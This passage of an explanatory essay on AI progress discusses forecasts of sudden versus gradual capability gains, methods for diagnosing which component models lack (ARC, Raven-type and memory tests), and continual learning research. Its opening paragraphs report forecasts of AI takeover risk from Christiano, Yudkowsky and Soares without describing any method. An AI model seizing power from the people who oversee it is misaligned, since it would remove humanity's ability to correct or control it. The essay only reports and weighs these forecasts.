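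Christiano now forecasts shorter timelines than that. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

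Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's main short-term worry, which is that AI development is becoming automated and that this will rapidly increase the quality and quantity of work on AI. This is the feedback loop he described in 2021, and he has not adopted the view that a last missing component will make AI suddenly far more capable. His proposed remedy does concern components, though, because he wants laboratories to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now."

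The new forecast fits poorly with the 2018 one. World output has not been growing at close to 19% a year, the rate that would double it in four years. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and doubled world output within a year or two, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first. In 2021 Yudkowsky raised nearly the same case, with 2025 as the date, and Christiano accepted that it would make his prediction wrong. So Christiano may be right that the technology improves smoothly but wrong about how much warning there would be from economic growth.

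Yudkowsky and Soares think a sudden jump is fairly likely, but their case does not depend on one. They expect disaster from any AI that surpasses people, whether it gets there quickly or slowly. They suggest that any of a dozen factors, including long-term memory and continual learning, could turn out to be the missing piece. They see possible thresholds mainly as a reason to act before the danger is obvious.

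### Would a new paradigm start where the old one stopped?

Many people who doubt that language models can reach AGI are reassured by the idea that a new paradigm must come first. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that this should not reassure them. If they are right that a new paradigm is needed, how different does it have to be?

Alexander arranges the history of AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through multilayer networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to RLHF (2022) and reasoning models (2024). AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field took a wrong turn with the transformer. LeCun expects AGI to come from some other kind of deep learning, while Marcus expects it to come from deep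 learning combined with something else.

Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should arrive in about nine years. An advance as big as deep learning should take about sixteen. He then gives each a 25% chance of arriving sooner, within three years for an advance the size of the transformer and within five for one the size of deep learning.

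These figures follow from a simple formula. If *a* years have passed, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

*a* / (*a* + *t*)

The formula gives a 50% chance of waiting more than nine years for another advance like the transformer and more than sixteen for another like deep learning (*t* = *a*). The chance of waiting more than 3 and 5.3 years, respectively, is 75% (*t* = *a*/3). Alexander also mentions the formula's long tail but doesn't put numbers on it: there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 and 48 years (*t* = 3*a*).

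The formula uses only the time since the last advance, so the answer depends heavily on which advances count. If an advance the size of reasoning training would be enough, that time is measured from 2024 and the typical wait is only two years. If AGI needs two further breakthroughs, the two waits are added together. Alexander regards the estimates as an upper bound because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon add to it. The estimates are still good enough to support his point that AGI could need a new paradigm without being far away.

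He also expects developers to make full use of the discovery soon after it is made. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and, he argues, "we've already scaled up". If a new paradigm were invented in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could soon use it to train models at the scale of a human brain.

The essay concludes that the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models are the final paradigm. It argues that new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after the old method stopped turning compute into results efficiently, and that laboratories won't risk anything else while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stops producing improvements, the essay predicts a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have, after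 which progress will resume from where it stopped, at the same rate.

A last missing component could bring sudden gains if the hardware to scale it up already existed. Transformers were scaled up gradually as hardware became available. The big transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train, and GPT-3, three years later, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, nearly 14,000 times as many. Everyone could see the models in between. A laboratory that already owned the machines could cover the same range in months and publish nothing until the end. The new method might well start out worse than language models, as Christiano would expect, and pass them soon afterwards. Nothing about the level language models had reached would make the new method slow down there.

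A component discovered late can also bring a larger immediate gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from scaling fits that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. With compute growing fourfold a year, the first figure equals a little over three years of growth and the second a little over four. On these rough numbers, finding the transformer six years late would have added about one year of compute growth to the jump, which is noticeable but not enough to turn a modest advance into an overwhelming one.

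Reasoning training, the latest item in Alexander's tree, supports half of his claim. It was an addition to existing models, and it started only about nine months ahead of the old trend. But progress then continued at more than twice the old rate. Components added to language models will probably start near the level that earlier models had reached. A replacement for language models could behave differently. Alexander notes that laboratories will avoid betting on one while scaling works, which makes a replacement more worrying because the compute available for it keeps growing.

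### What the two sides predict

Christiano complained in 2021 that his disagreement with Yudkowsky led to few differences in their predictions about the time before the end. They differ more about the final year or so.

| What to look at | If a worse version comes first | If a last component makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The best systems a year before superintelligence | Can do nearly the same things, but more slowly | May have almost all the parts and still lack the decisive ability |
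| AI's contribution to AI research | Doubles the field's speed, then doubles it again | May go from minor to dominant within weeks |
| AI's income | Reaches trillions of dollars a year | May stay modest, because the decisive system is still a prototype |
| The leading developer | One of several well-funded rivals close together | Possibly a small group with an idea the others lack |

Observable events could refute Christiano's view, for instance if an obscure method suddenly beat the products of companies that had spent billions. In 2021 he predicted that investment would rise rapidly and that coding assistants would get steadily less bad, and both have happened. Yudkowsky declined to forecast the progress of coding assistants, and said he would have little right to be surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Ten years of economically important AI without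 AGI would have surprised him only mildly. The successes since 2021 therefore support Christiano's view but are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, because his prediction is mostly about a system that does not exist yet.

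## How can researchers tell which component is missing?

Christiano's argument works best when laboratories know which component is weak. Researchers have three main ways to find out. They can sort a system's failures by cause, check whether an error shrinks as models grow, or supply by hand what the missing component would provide and measure the gain. Each method can mislead, and their results sometimes conflict.

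### Sorting failures by cause

Much of the evidence comes from ARC, a benchmark of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, but each has its own rule, so memorised answers help little.

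In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's attempts at 50 puzzles from Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC. They divided each solution into four steps: seeing the examples, inferring the rule, seeing the test grid and applying the rule. They read the model's written reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Of 44 failures, 39 began with a misread grid and 5 with faulty reasoning.

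GPT-4o apparently needed better perception more than better reasoning. But the sorting rule tends to attribute failures to early steps. A model that misread a grid might have failed to find the pattern even if it had read the grid correctly. Researchers can't tell from the count, because the model never had the right grid to reason about.

A category can also describe a failure well without identifying its cause. ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reviewed 160 replays by two models that had scored below 1% (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

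The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one button turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the bucket before pouring. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one and then moved on to others. A model might do either because it reasons badly, because it has lost track of earlier observations, or because its training rewarded the wrong habits, and each cause would need a different fix.

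Sorting only the failures also misses weaknesses hidden by lucky successes. Opus cleared the first level of one game in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what a click did, then got stuck on the next level, where the mistake mattered. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) looked for the same problem in ARC-style puzzles by asking models to state the rules they had used, and found that scores can overestimate how well models grasp the intended ideas.

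### Does the error shrink with scale?

If an error steadily declines as developers train larger models, more compute may be enough to fix it, but if it hardly changes, something else is probably missing.

The original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, seemed a clear case of the latter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier. Patel's June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet* discusses a 240-million-parameter model that had scored 35%. Its developer, Jack Cole, had trained it on millions of generated puzzles and adjusted its weights separately for each test puzzle. Chollet said that without this last step such a model would get only 1–2%. The model had less than a seven-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but beat much larger models,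 so size can't have been the main thing those models lacked.

A flat score can hide steady progress. In December 2024, the blogger anokas grouped ARC-AGI puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. Even early models did well on the smallest puzzles, and each newer model could handle larger ones. Models before o3, OpenAI's second major reasoning model, struggled above about 512 cells. Most puzzles had around 1,024, and o3 could handle perhaps 4,096. The overall score therefore stayed low while the limit rose through sizes that few puzzles had, then jumped when the limit passed the size of most puzzles.

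Researchers can also easily make the opposite mistake, crediting a model's larger size when an error shrank because developers changed the data or the post-training. Separating these causes cleanly requires models of several sizes with otherwise identical training, and laboratories seldom release such a series.

### Supplying the missing part by hand

Substitution avoids that problem by keeping the model fixed. A person, or sometimes another program, does one component's work, and researchers measure how much the score rises.

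Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which people complete a three-by-three pattern of figures. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that leading models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received text descriptions of the puzzles instead of images, enough to outperform most people. The puzzles required the same logic either way, so Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models lacked perception rather than reasoning.

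Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found gaps of similar size on Raven-type puzzles. But the text and image puzzles were different sets, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap. Their memory test gives a closer comparison because models play the same game in text and in images. They search 12 boxes for hidden tokens and lose points for avoidable errors, such as reopening a box they know is empty. The text version numbers the boxes, and the image version shows them in a picture. All scores below are out of 100.

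| Model | Raven-type puzzles, text | Raven-type puzzles, images | Box search, text | Box search, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 27.9 | 100.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0 | 20.7 | 86.6 | 0.5 |
| o4-mini | 45.0 | 20.7 | 81.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5 | 49.3 | 76.0 | 13.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini could keep track of the boxes fairly well in the text version, though a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that they had terrible memories. When they had to work from pictures, their most common error was to choose a box that didn't exist.

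However, a description may also do part of the reasoning by pointing out which features matter. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by having the model describe each picture without seeing the others. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) had people check 209 descriptions to make sure that none gave away the rule or the answer. Even so, they point out that models may simply work better with text, so a higher score doesn't prove that the models had misread the image.

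*VRIQ* also asked models to describe puzzles before solving them. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still got about 9–12% of the puzzles wrong when their descriptions were correct, so perception wasn't their only weakness. The test left out puzzles with rotated figures and three-dimensional shapes, because a full description in words would have lost too much or revealed the solution.

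Substitution can also fail because the model doesn't use the help. Haznitrama and colleagues let models keep notes and gave them hints about patterns. The notes and hints helped fairly consistently on a card-sorting test but only a little on the other two tests. A small gain could mean that the component was never missing, or that the model lacks the skill to use the help.

Researchers can run the test in reverse by making one component's work harder while leaving the rest alone. The blogger anokas duplicated every row and column of some ARC puzzles, which quadrupled the number of cells in each grid but kept the rule the same. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had solved 39 of these puzzles at the normal size, but it solved only 8 of those 39 when they were enlarged. People find large grids no harder than small ones. The experiment shows that size alone can make a model fail a puzzle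 whose rule it has already found, but not how many of its failures on the original puzzles had this cause.

### When a task fails for two reasons

Single tests can badly understate a component's importance. Suppose an AI agent fails 100 tasks. It loses information it needs in 60 of them and misreads an image in 50, and 30 tasks involve both faults. That leaves 30 tasks with only a memory fault, 20 with only a perception fault, and 20 with some other fault. Assume that a task succeeds once every fault in it is fixed.

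| Repair | Tasks rescued |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 30 |
| Perception only | 20 |
| Both | 80 |

The two repairs rescue tasks that add up to 50 when tested separately, but together they rescue 80. Repairing memory rescues 30 tasks if engineers do it first and 60 if they do it after repairing perception. Researchers who tried only the memory repair would conclude that 70% of the failures had nothing to do with memory, although memory failed in 60% of all the failed tasks.

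Sorting failures by their earliest fault would give yet another answer. If the agent reads its images before it loses any information, this method assigns 50 failures to perception and 30 to memory, so perception looks like the bigger problem. Repairing each component on its own makes memory look bigger.

In a similar experiment, Wang and colleagues reran the same 50 puzzles after GPT-4o had described each grid in words.

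| Result | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 6 | 13 |
| Failed first in perception | 39 | 24 |
| Failed first in reasoning | 5 | 13 |

Perception failures fell by 15, but reasoning failures rose by 8, so only 7 more puzzles were solved. Evidently, some of the puzzles that GPT-4o had misread were also too hard for it to reason through. Wang and colleagues are right that perception was the larger problem, but perfect perception would not necessarily remove all of the failures they estimate it caused, about 80% of the total across three benchmarks.

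On another benchmark, however, better perception was nearly enough for a weaker model to match a stronger one. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, solved 22% of a set of puzzles about which objects switch on a light. It solved 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o working alone solved 93%. GPT-4o's descriptions thus closed about 85% of the gap between the two models.

When faults overlap, researchers can make every repair at once and then undo the repairs one at a time, much like an ablation. This takes far fewer tests than trying every combination of repairs, since ten candidate components allow 1,024 combinations. In the invented example, undoing the memory repair loses 60 tasks and undoing the perception repair loses 50, which matches the number of tasks each fault affects. However, the method requires a working substitute for every component, including any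 that nobody has thought of.

### Chollet's diagnosis and three versions of ARC

In the June 2024 interview, Chollet said that language models failed at ARC because they could not adapt at test time. They could retrieve a memorised procedure for a familiar kind of problem but not construct a new one for an unfamiliar problem. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year.

Patel suggested that the models might instead lack visual experience, since they received the grids as strings of digits. Chollet answered that the grids were small and easy to write out as text, and that models trained on some of the puzzles had no trouble with slight variations on them. Patel also said that many people who believed in scaling agreed that models needed to do more work at test time, but expected this to be a fairly simple addition to a large model. Chollet replied, "It is everything." So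 the two camps named much the same component but disagreed about how hard it would be to build.

Six months later, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person.

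Chollet correctly identified the kind of component that was missing but misjudged how soon it would arrive. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning and used another model to judge them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero later learned to reason at length through ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so a built-in search was probably unnecessary.

The result didn't settle the dispute over perception either. According to anokas, ARC may have exaggerated o3's progress because o3 was the first model that could work with grids of the usual size. Reasoning at length may well help with both reading grids and finding rules, since it lets a model check a grid row by row and try out rules. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, go further and treat the puzzles purely as the task of turning one image into another.

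Chollet and ARC Prize responded to each success with a harder version. The scores for late 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Early result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5%, GPT-4o in 2024 | 98.5%, several models |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 37.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.26%, best model at launch | 100%, GPT-6.2 |

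For a while, a workaround scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than models did on their own. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop the defining theme of 2025. A refinement loop is software that uses feedback to improve a solution to each puzzle over repeated rounds. ARC Prize (2025) reports that one such loop, built around Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 a puzzle, while the best model on its own scored 37.6% at $2.20. Less than a year later, models no longer needed the loop.

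Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. ARC Prize (2026) presented the benchmark in March as a measure of whether AI could explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% at the start of September.

One experiment shows that part of the remaining gap came from the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two versions of this software. In the standard version, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other version also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With the same model and reasoning effort, the score rose from 54.8% to 99.9%, and the cost fell by more than half.

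Astra clearly needed some way to preserve its reasoning. But it scored over 50% even without one, so better software can't explain the whole rise from under 1%. The comparison has no score for an older model with its reasoning preserved. As in the invented example, that fourth result would show how much of the gain depended on combining the better model with preserved reasoning.

### Scoring earlier predictions

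Other researchers have also said publicly what AI systems lacked. Yann LeCun claimed in a January 2022 interview that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that neural networks needed built-in machinery for manipulating symbols like those in algebra or computer code.

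Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) describes "unhobbling" steps, which are changes that free abilities a model already has. Three were still to come: thinking for longer, using a computer as people do, and learning the background of a job as a new employee would. In the essay *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis expected that no known method would lead to AGI and that reasoning training would not generalise far beyond tasks whose results are easy to check.

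| Who | When | Component named | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | January 2022 | A model of the physical world, learned from more than text | Chatbots soon answered the table question, but in late 2025 the best models were still near chance at judging whether videos were physically possible |
| Marcus | March 2022 | Built-in symbol manipulation | Models went far without it, partly by writing code, but GPT-5 still made up answers to over 30% of the questions in one factual test |
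| Chollet | June 2024 | Adaptation at test time | Reasoning models supplied a form of it within months |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Longer thinking, computer use, learning a job's background | The first two arrived in early form by October 2024, while long context and notes supply only part of the third |
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | An unknown new approach | AI solved many prominent open problems in mathematics in 2026 |
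| Khoja and Hiscott | October 2025 | Nothing new for visual reasoning, only ordinary engineering | Scores rose quickly, but on *VRIQ* the best models of 2026 remained below people |
| ARC Prize | March 2026 | Exploring, learning and adapting | ARC-AGI-3 scores went from 0.26% to 99.95% in under six months |

Aschenbrenner's list has held up best, probably because it named parts that laboratories were already building. ARC Prize notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 at work on search at test time. Predicting a component is much easier for someone who knows what laboratories are developing, though the prediction is no less useful to everyone else.

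Ruthenis's forecast is harder to score. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would probably not solve mathematics and underestimated the later progress, but also acknowledged that success in mathematics might invalidate the essay's other predictions. It's still unknown whether a new approach produced the mathematical results.

The most common error in these predictions is to name a symptom instead of a mechanism. For example, "cannot adapt to unfamiliar situations" describes behavior that could result from poor perception, too little room for reasoning, or software that discards earlier thoughts. On ARC, each of these probably caused it at some point. Such a forecast is hard to refute, because almost any improvement can count as the missing part, and it gives engineers little idea of what to build. A forecaster who named a mechanism could predict how much the score should rise when somebody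 supplies it.

ARC Prize made one specific forecast of this kind, and it was wrong. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize staff expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems could finish. But Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

The other recurring error is overlooking workarounds. LeCun was probably right that text is a poor way to learn physics, but there is so much text that models picked up a good deal of everyday physics from it anyway. Marcus wanted symbols built into the system, but language models learned to write them instead. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand to keep track of objects and plan its moves. When it had access to a code sandbox, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners.

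Workarounds often cost more at first, as o3's price per puzzle shows, and they may cover only some of the tasks that a proper component would. Even so, they make it much riskier to claim that a model can't do a task without a new component than to claim that it lacks the component.

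## Which components do AI systems still lack in late 2026?

Most forecasts of a missing component start from one weakness the forecaster has noticed. Researchers can also list the abilities people have, test a model on each and look for the low scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) takes this approach. It uses ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and sets 100% at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

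The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because neither could retain anything new after its training ended. GPT-5 therefore averaged 63% on the other nine.

Khoja, who also worked on the definition, and Hiscott sort the advances that might fill these gaps into three sizes. Routine engineering brings steady gains with known methods. A standard breakthrough is about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did. The table lists four of GPT-5's weak areas and the size of advance they expected each to need.

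| Weak area | Evidence in 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, up from GPT-4o's 43.8%; people average 88.9% | Routine engineering |
| Memory for places | 59.7% on a navigation test, up from GPT-4o's 38.8% but still below people | Routine engineering |
| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models were well ahead of those from the largest laboratories | Routine engineering |
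| Storing long-term memories | Zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Standard breakthrough |

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would pass 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even a model with full marks in the other nine abilities would need half marks for storing memories to reach 95%.

Reasoning seems to have improved most since then. Khoja and Hiscott treated puzzles like those in ARC as the main obstacle to full marks for reasoning, and models have now nearly solved the first two versions of ARC. Vision has also improved but still lags behind human vision.

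How much the zero matters depends on how the abilities combine. In an average, it lowers a model's score by ten points at most. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, but if the ten scores were multiplied together, GPT-5 would have scored zero overall, even though people found it useful every day. The average is probably closer to the truth for a job that takes an hour, but a model that remembers nothing from the day before may be nearly useless for a job that takes a person six months to learn, however good its other scores are.

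### Why developers freeze the weights

Continual learning, or lasting learning after deployment, is hard mainly because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks over 35 years ago. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

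We can see how this happens in a model with only two weights, which computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. With both weights at 1, the model correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Now suppose it must also learn to give 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this input, so training raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second alone. The model then gives 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

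Weights of 3 and −1 would have got both examples right, so the model could have stored both facts. Training didn't reach those weights because the old example was no longer in the data. Training on the two examples alternately would have reached them, which is why developers mix old data with new when they update a model. This works well enough for occasional updates in a laboratory, but a model that learned all day from thousands of users would need a constant supply of well-chosen old examples.

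People forget more gradually. In the usual account, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network. A language model has no equivalent of the hippocampus.

There are other reasons to freeze the weights. If every conversation changed the model, hostile users could teach it to misbehave, and well-meaning ones might make it forget its training. Giving each user a different set of weights would also cost more. A company normally saves a great deal of computing by running many users' requests through one shared set at the same time, but it would have to load and run separate sets individually.

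A single workplace also produces little data. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that a day's or even a month's record of work is a tiny training set. Training on so little data may bring out what the model already knows, but won't reliably teach it anything new.

Developers can partly get around this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the main weights and trains small extra layers on top of them. An adapter takes up about as much storage as a short phone video. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

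### Notes in place of learning

The more common substitute is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model text to read. Chatbots that seem to remember a user are looking up saved text. Coding agents begin each session with a file of project instructions, and scaffolds condense long histories into summaries. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the model to a patient who can't form new memories and relies on diaries and whiteboards.

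*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models can learn continually by keeping notes, well enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context window, plus longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes a tenth as much, the space lasts 500 days. By then there will be a newer model, which can inherit the notes, compress them and continue adding to them.

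On this view, people need to store memories in the brain's connections because their working memory holds only about ten things at once. A model can fit several books in its context window, so it has much less need to store memories in its weights.

The post attributes the weak performance of today's notes to the difficulty of writing them. The model has to identify which information it has that a fresh copy of itself lacks, then write it down briefly. Laboratories could train this skill directly. A model would finish a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would then attempt other tasks with those notes in its context window. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. Nobody had tested this sketch when the post appeared.

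The strongest objection is that some knowledge may be impossible to capture in notes. Reading a good violin manual, for example, doesn't make someone able to play. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning from text in the context window mostly recombines ideas the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones. Models also often use long texts inaccurately, so a million-token window is less useful than its size suggests.

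### Tests of learning from experience

A benchmark for continual learning has to separate learning from ordinary ability, since a strong model may do well on the tenth problem without having learned anything from the first nine. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran every system twice on the same problems, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh each time. Their measure is

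gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

In one of the six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names and some prices in cents and others in dollars. The model scores higher if it makes fewer exploratory searches. A system that remembers such oddities should need fewer searches as it goes along. Halfway through, the designers rename the tables and change some of the formats, so some of what the model has learned is out of date. Other tasks include forecasting sales, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase.

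The table compares different ways of keeping experience with the same two models.

| How the system keeps its experience | Gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent that condenses its history | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Software that stores and retrieves memories (Mem0) | not tested | 20.2% |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | not tested | 8.6% |
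| Notes that the model writes for itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |

No memory system clearly beat keeping the full history in the context window. The playbook was the most expensive method, at about $63 a run, and had one of the lowest gains. Notes lost at least a quarter of the benefit with Sonnet and over half with GPT-5.4, although the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model, gained 19.5% with its full history, less than the smaller Sonnet.

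These results count against *Prosaic Continual Learning*, at least for the models of early 2026. The full history did best in sequences of a few dozen problems, most of which would fit in a long context window. Six months of work would not fit, so an agent with a lasting job has to rely on notes or retrieval, which were no better and often worse. Models commonly failed by settling on a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback, which better notes alone wouldn't fix.

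A gain of 25% is hard to judge, though, because the benchmark has no human results for comparison. Experts confirmed that each task had something to learn, but even an ideal learner may not be able to reach the maximum score.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on professional tasks with five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best of 17 systems passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* interprets this as a sign that current models have difficulty learning continually from experience.

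A simpler explanation for the scores might be that the system is fairly good at each level and learns nothing between them. A system with a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would finish all five in 24% of the tasks (0.75 to the fifth power) and clear 46% of the levels, which almost exactly matches the results. But the scores could also come from a system whose learning just offsets the rising difficulty. The gain measure of Asawa and colleagues could distinguish between these two explanations.

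### Putting memories into the weights

Neither benchmark settles whether changing the weights would work better, and Asawa and colleagues say they did not test such methods. The best-known of these methods come from Google.

Titans, from December 2024, adds a small second network to the model as a long-term memory. This network learns to return the right value for a given key, much as attention matches keys to values, but it stores the pairs in its own weights instead of a growing cache. In simplified form, two steps update those weights, *M*, at each token:

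*S*<sub>new</sub> = η*S*<sub>old</sub> − θ × (gradient of the error in recalling the value from the key)

*M*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α)*M*<sub>old</sub> + *S*<sub>new</sub>

The gradient shows how the weights should change to reduce the error. If the memory already predicts the value well, the gradient is close to zero and the input barely changes the weights, whereas a surprising input produces a large gradient and a large change. The running total *S* carries some of that surprise to the next few tokens, since what follows a surprising event often matters too. The factor α makes old memories fade, and θ sets the step size. The model learns how strongly to store and how quickly to forget during ordinary training, and the main network stays frozen during use.

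Nested Learning, which the same team published in November 2025, starts from the observation that a standard transformer updates at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every token but retains nothing once the text is gone, while the weights persist but don't change after training. The team's Hope design adds blocks that update at rates between these two, so that faster blocks pick up new information and slower ones retain lasting knowledge.

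In one experiment, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost most of its Manchu when it learned Kalamang. With three levels of memory, it did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. This is the most direct evidence that memories in a model's weights can do something that text in its context window can't, or at least not reliably.

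The experiments were small. The table gives the largest run that *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports for each design. The last column is an estimate that assumes six operations per parameter per token.

| Design | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million | 30 billion | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Hope, trained from scratch | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 7.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
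| Hope's memory blocks added to Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 billion extra | 7.2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, on top of Llama's own training |

Even the largest of these runs used about a four-hundredth of the compute that trained GPT-3 in 2020. The effect could grow with scale, since small tests badly underestimated the transformer, or it could shrink, as many promising effects do. On short texts, transformers with ordinary attention still recalled facts better than Hope did.

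Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu thought a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own data from its experiences and decide what problem it was solving. The published tests measured whether Hope kept its memories, but not whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, who led the work on Nested Learning, also doubted that it was enough.

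In October 2026, Behrouz and a colleague proposed another method in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. It adds a sleep phase meant to let a model absorb new facts and reason better without losing old knowledge. The paper opens by describing language models as "largely static" once deployed. Earlier that year, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also found that no frontier model could learn by updating its weights during use.

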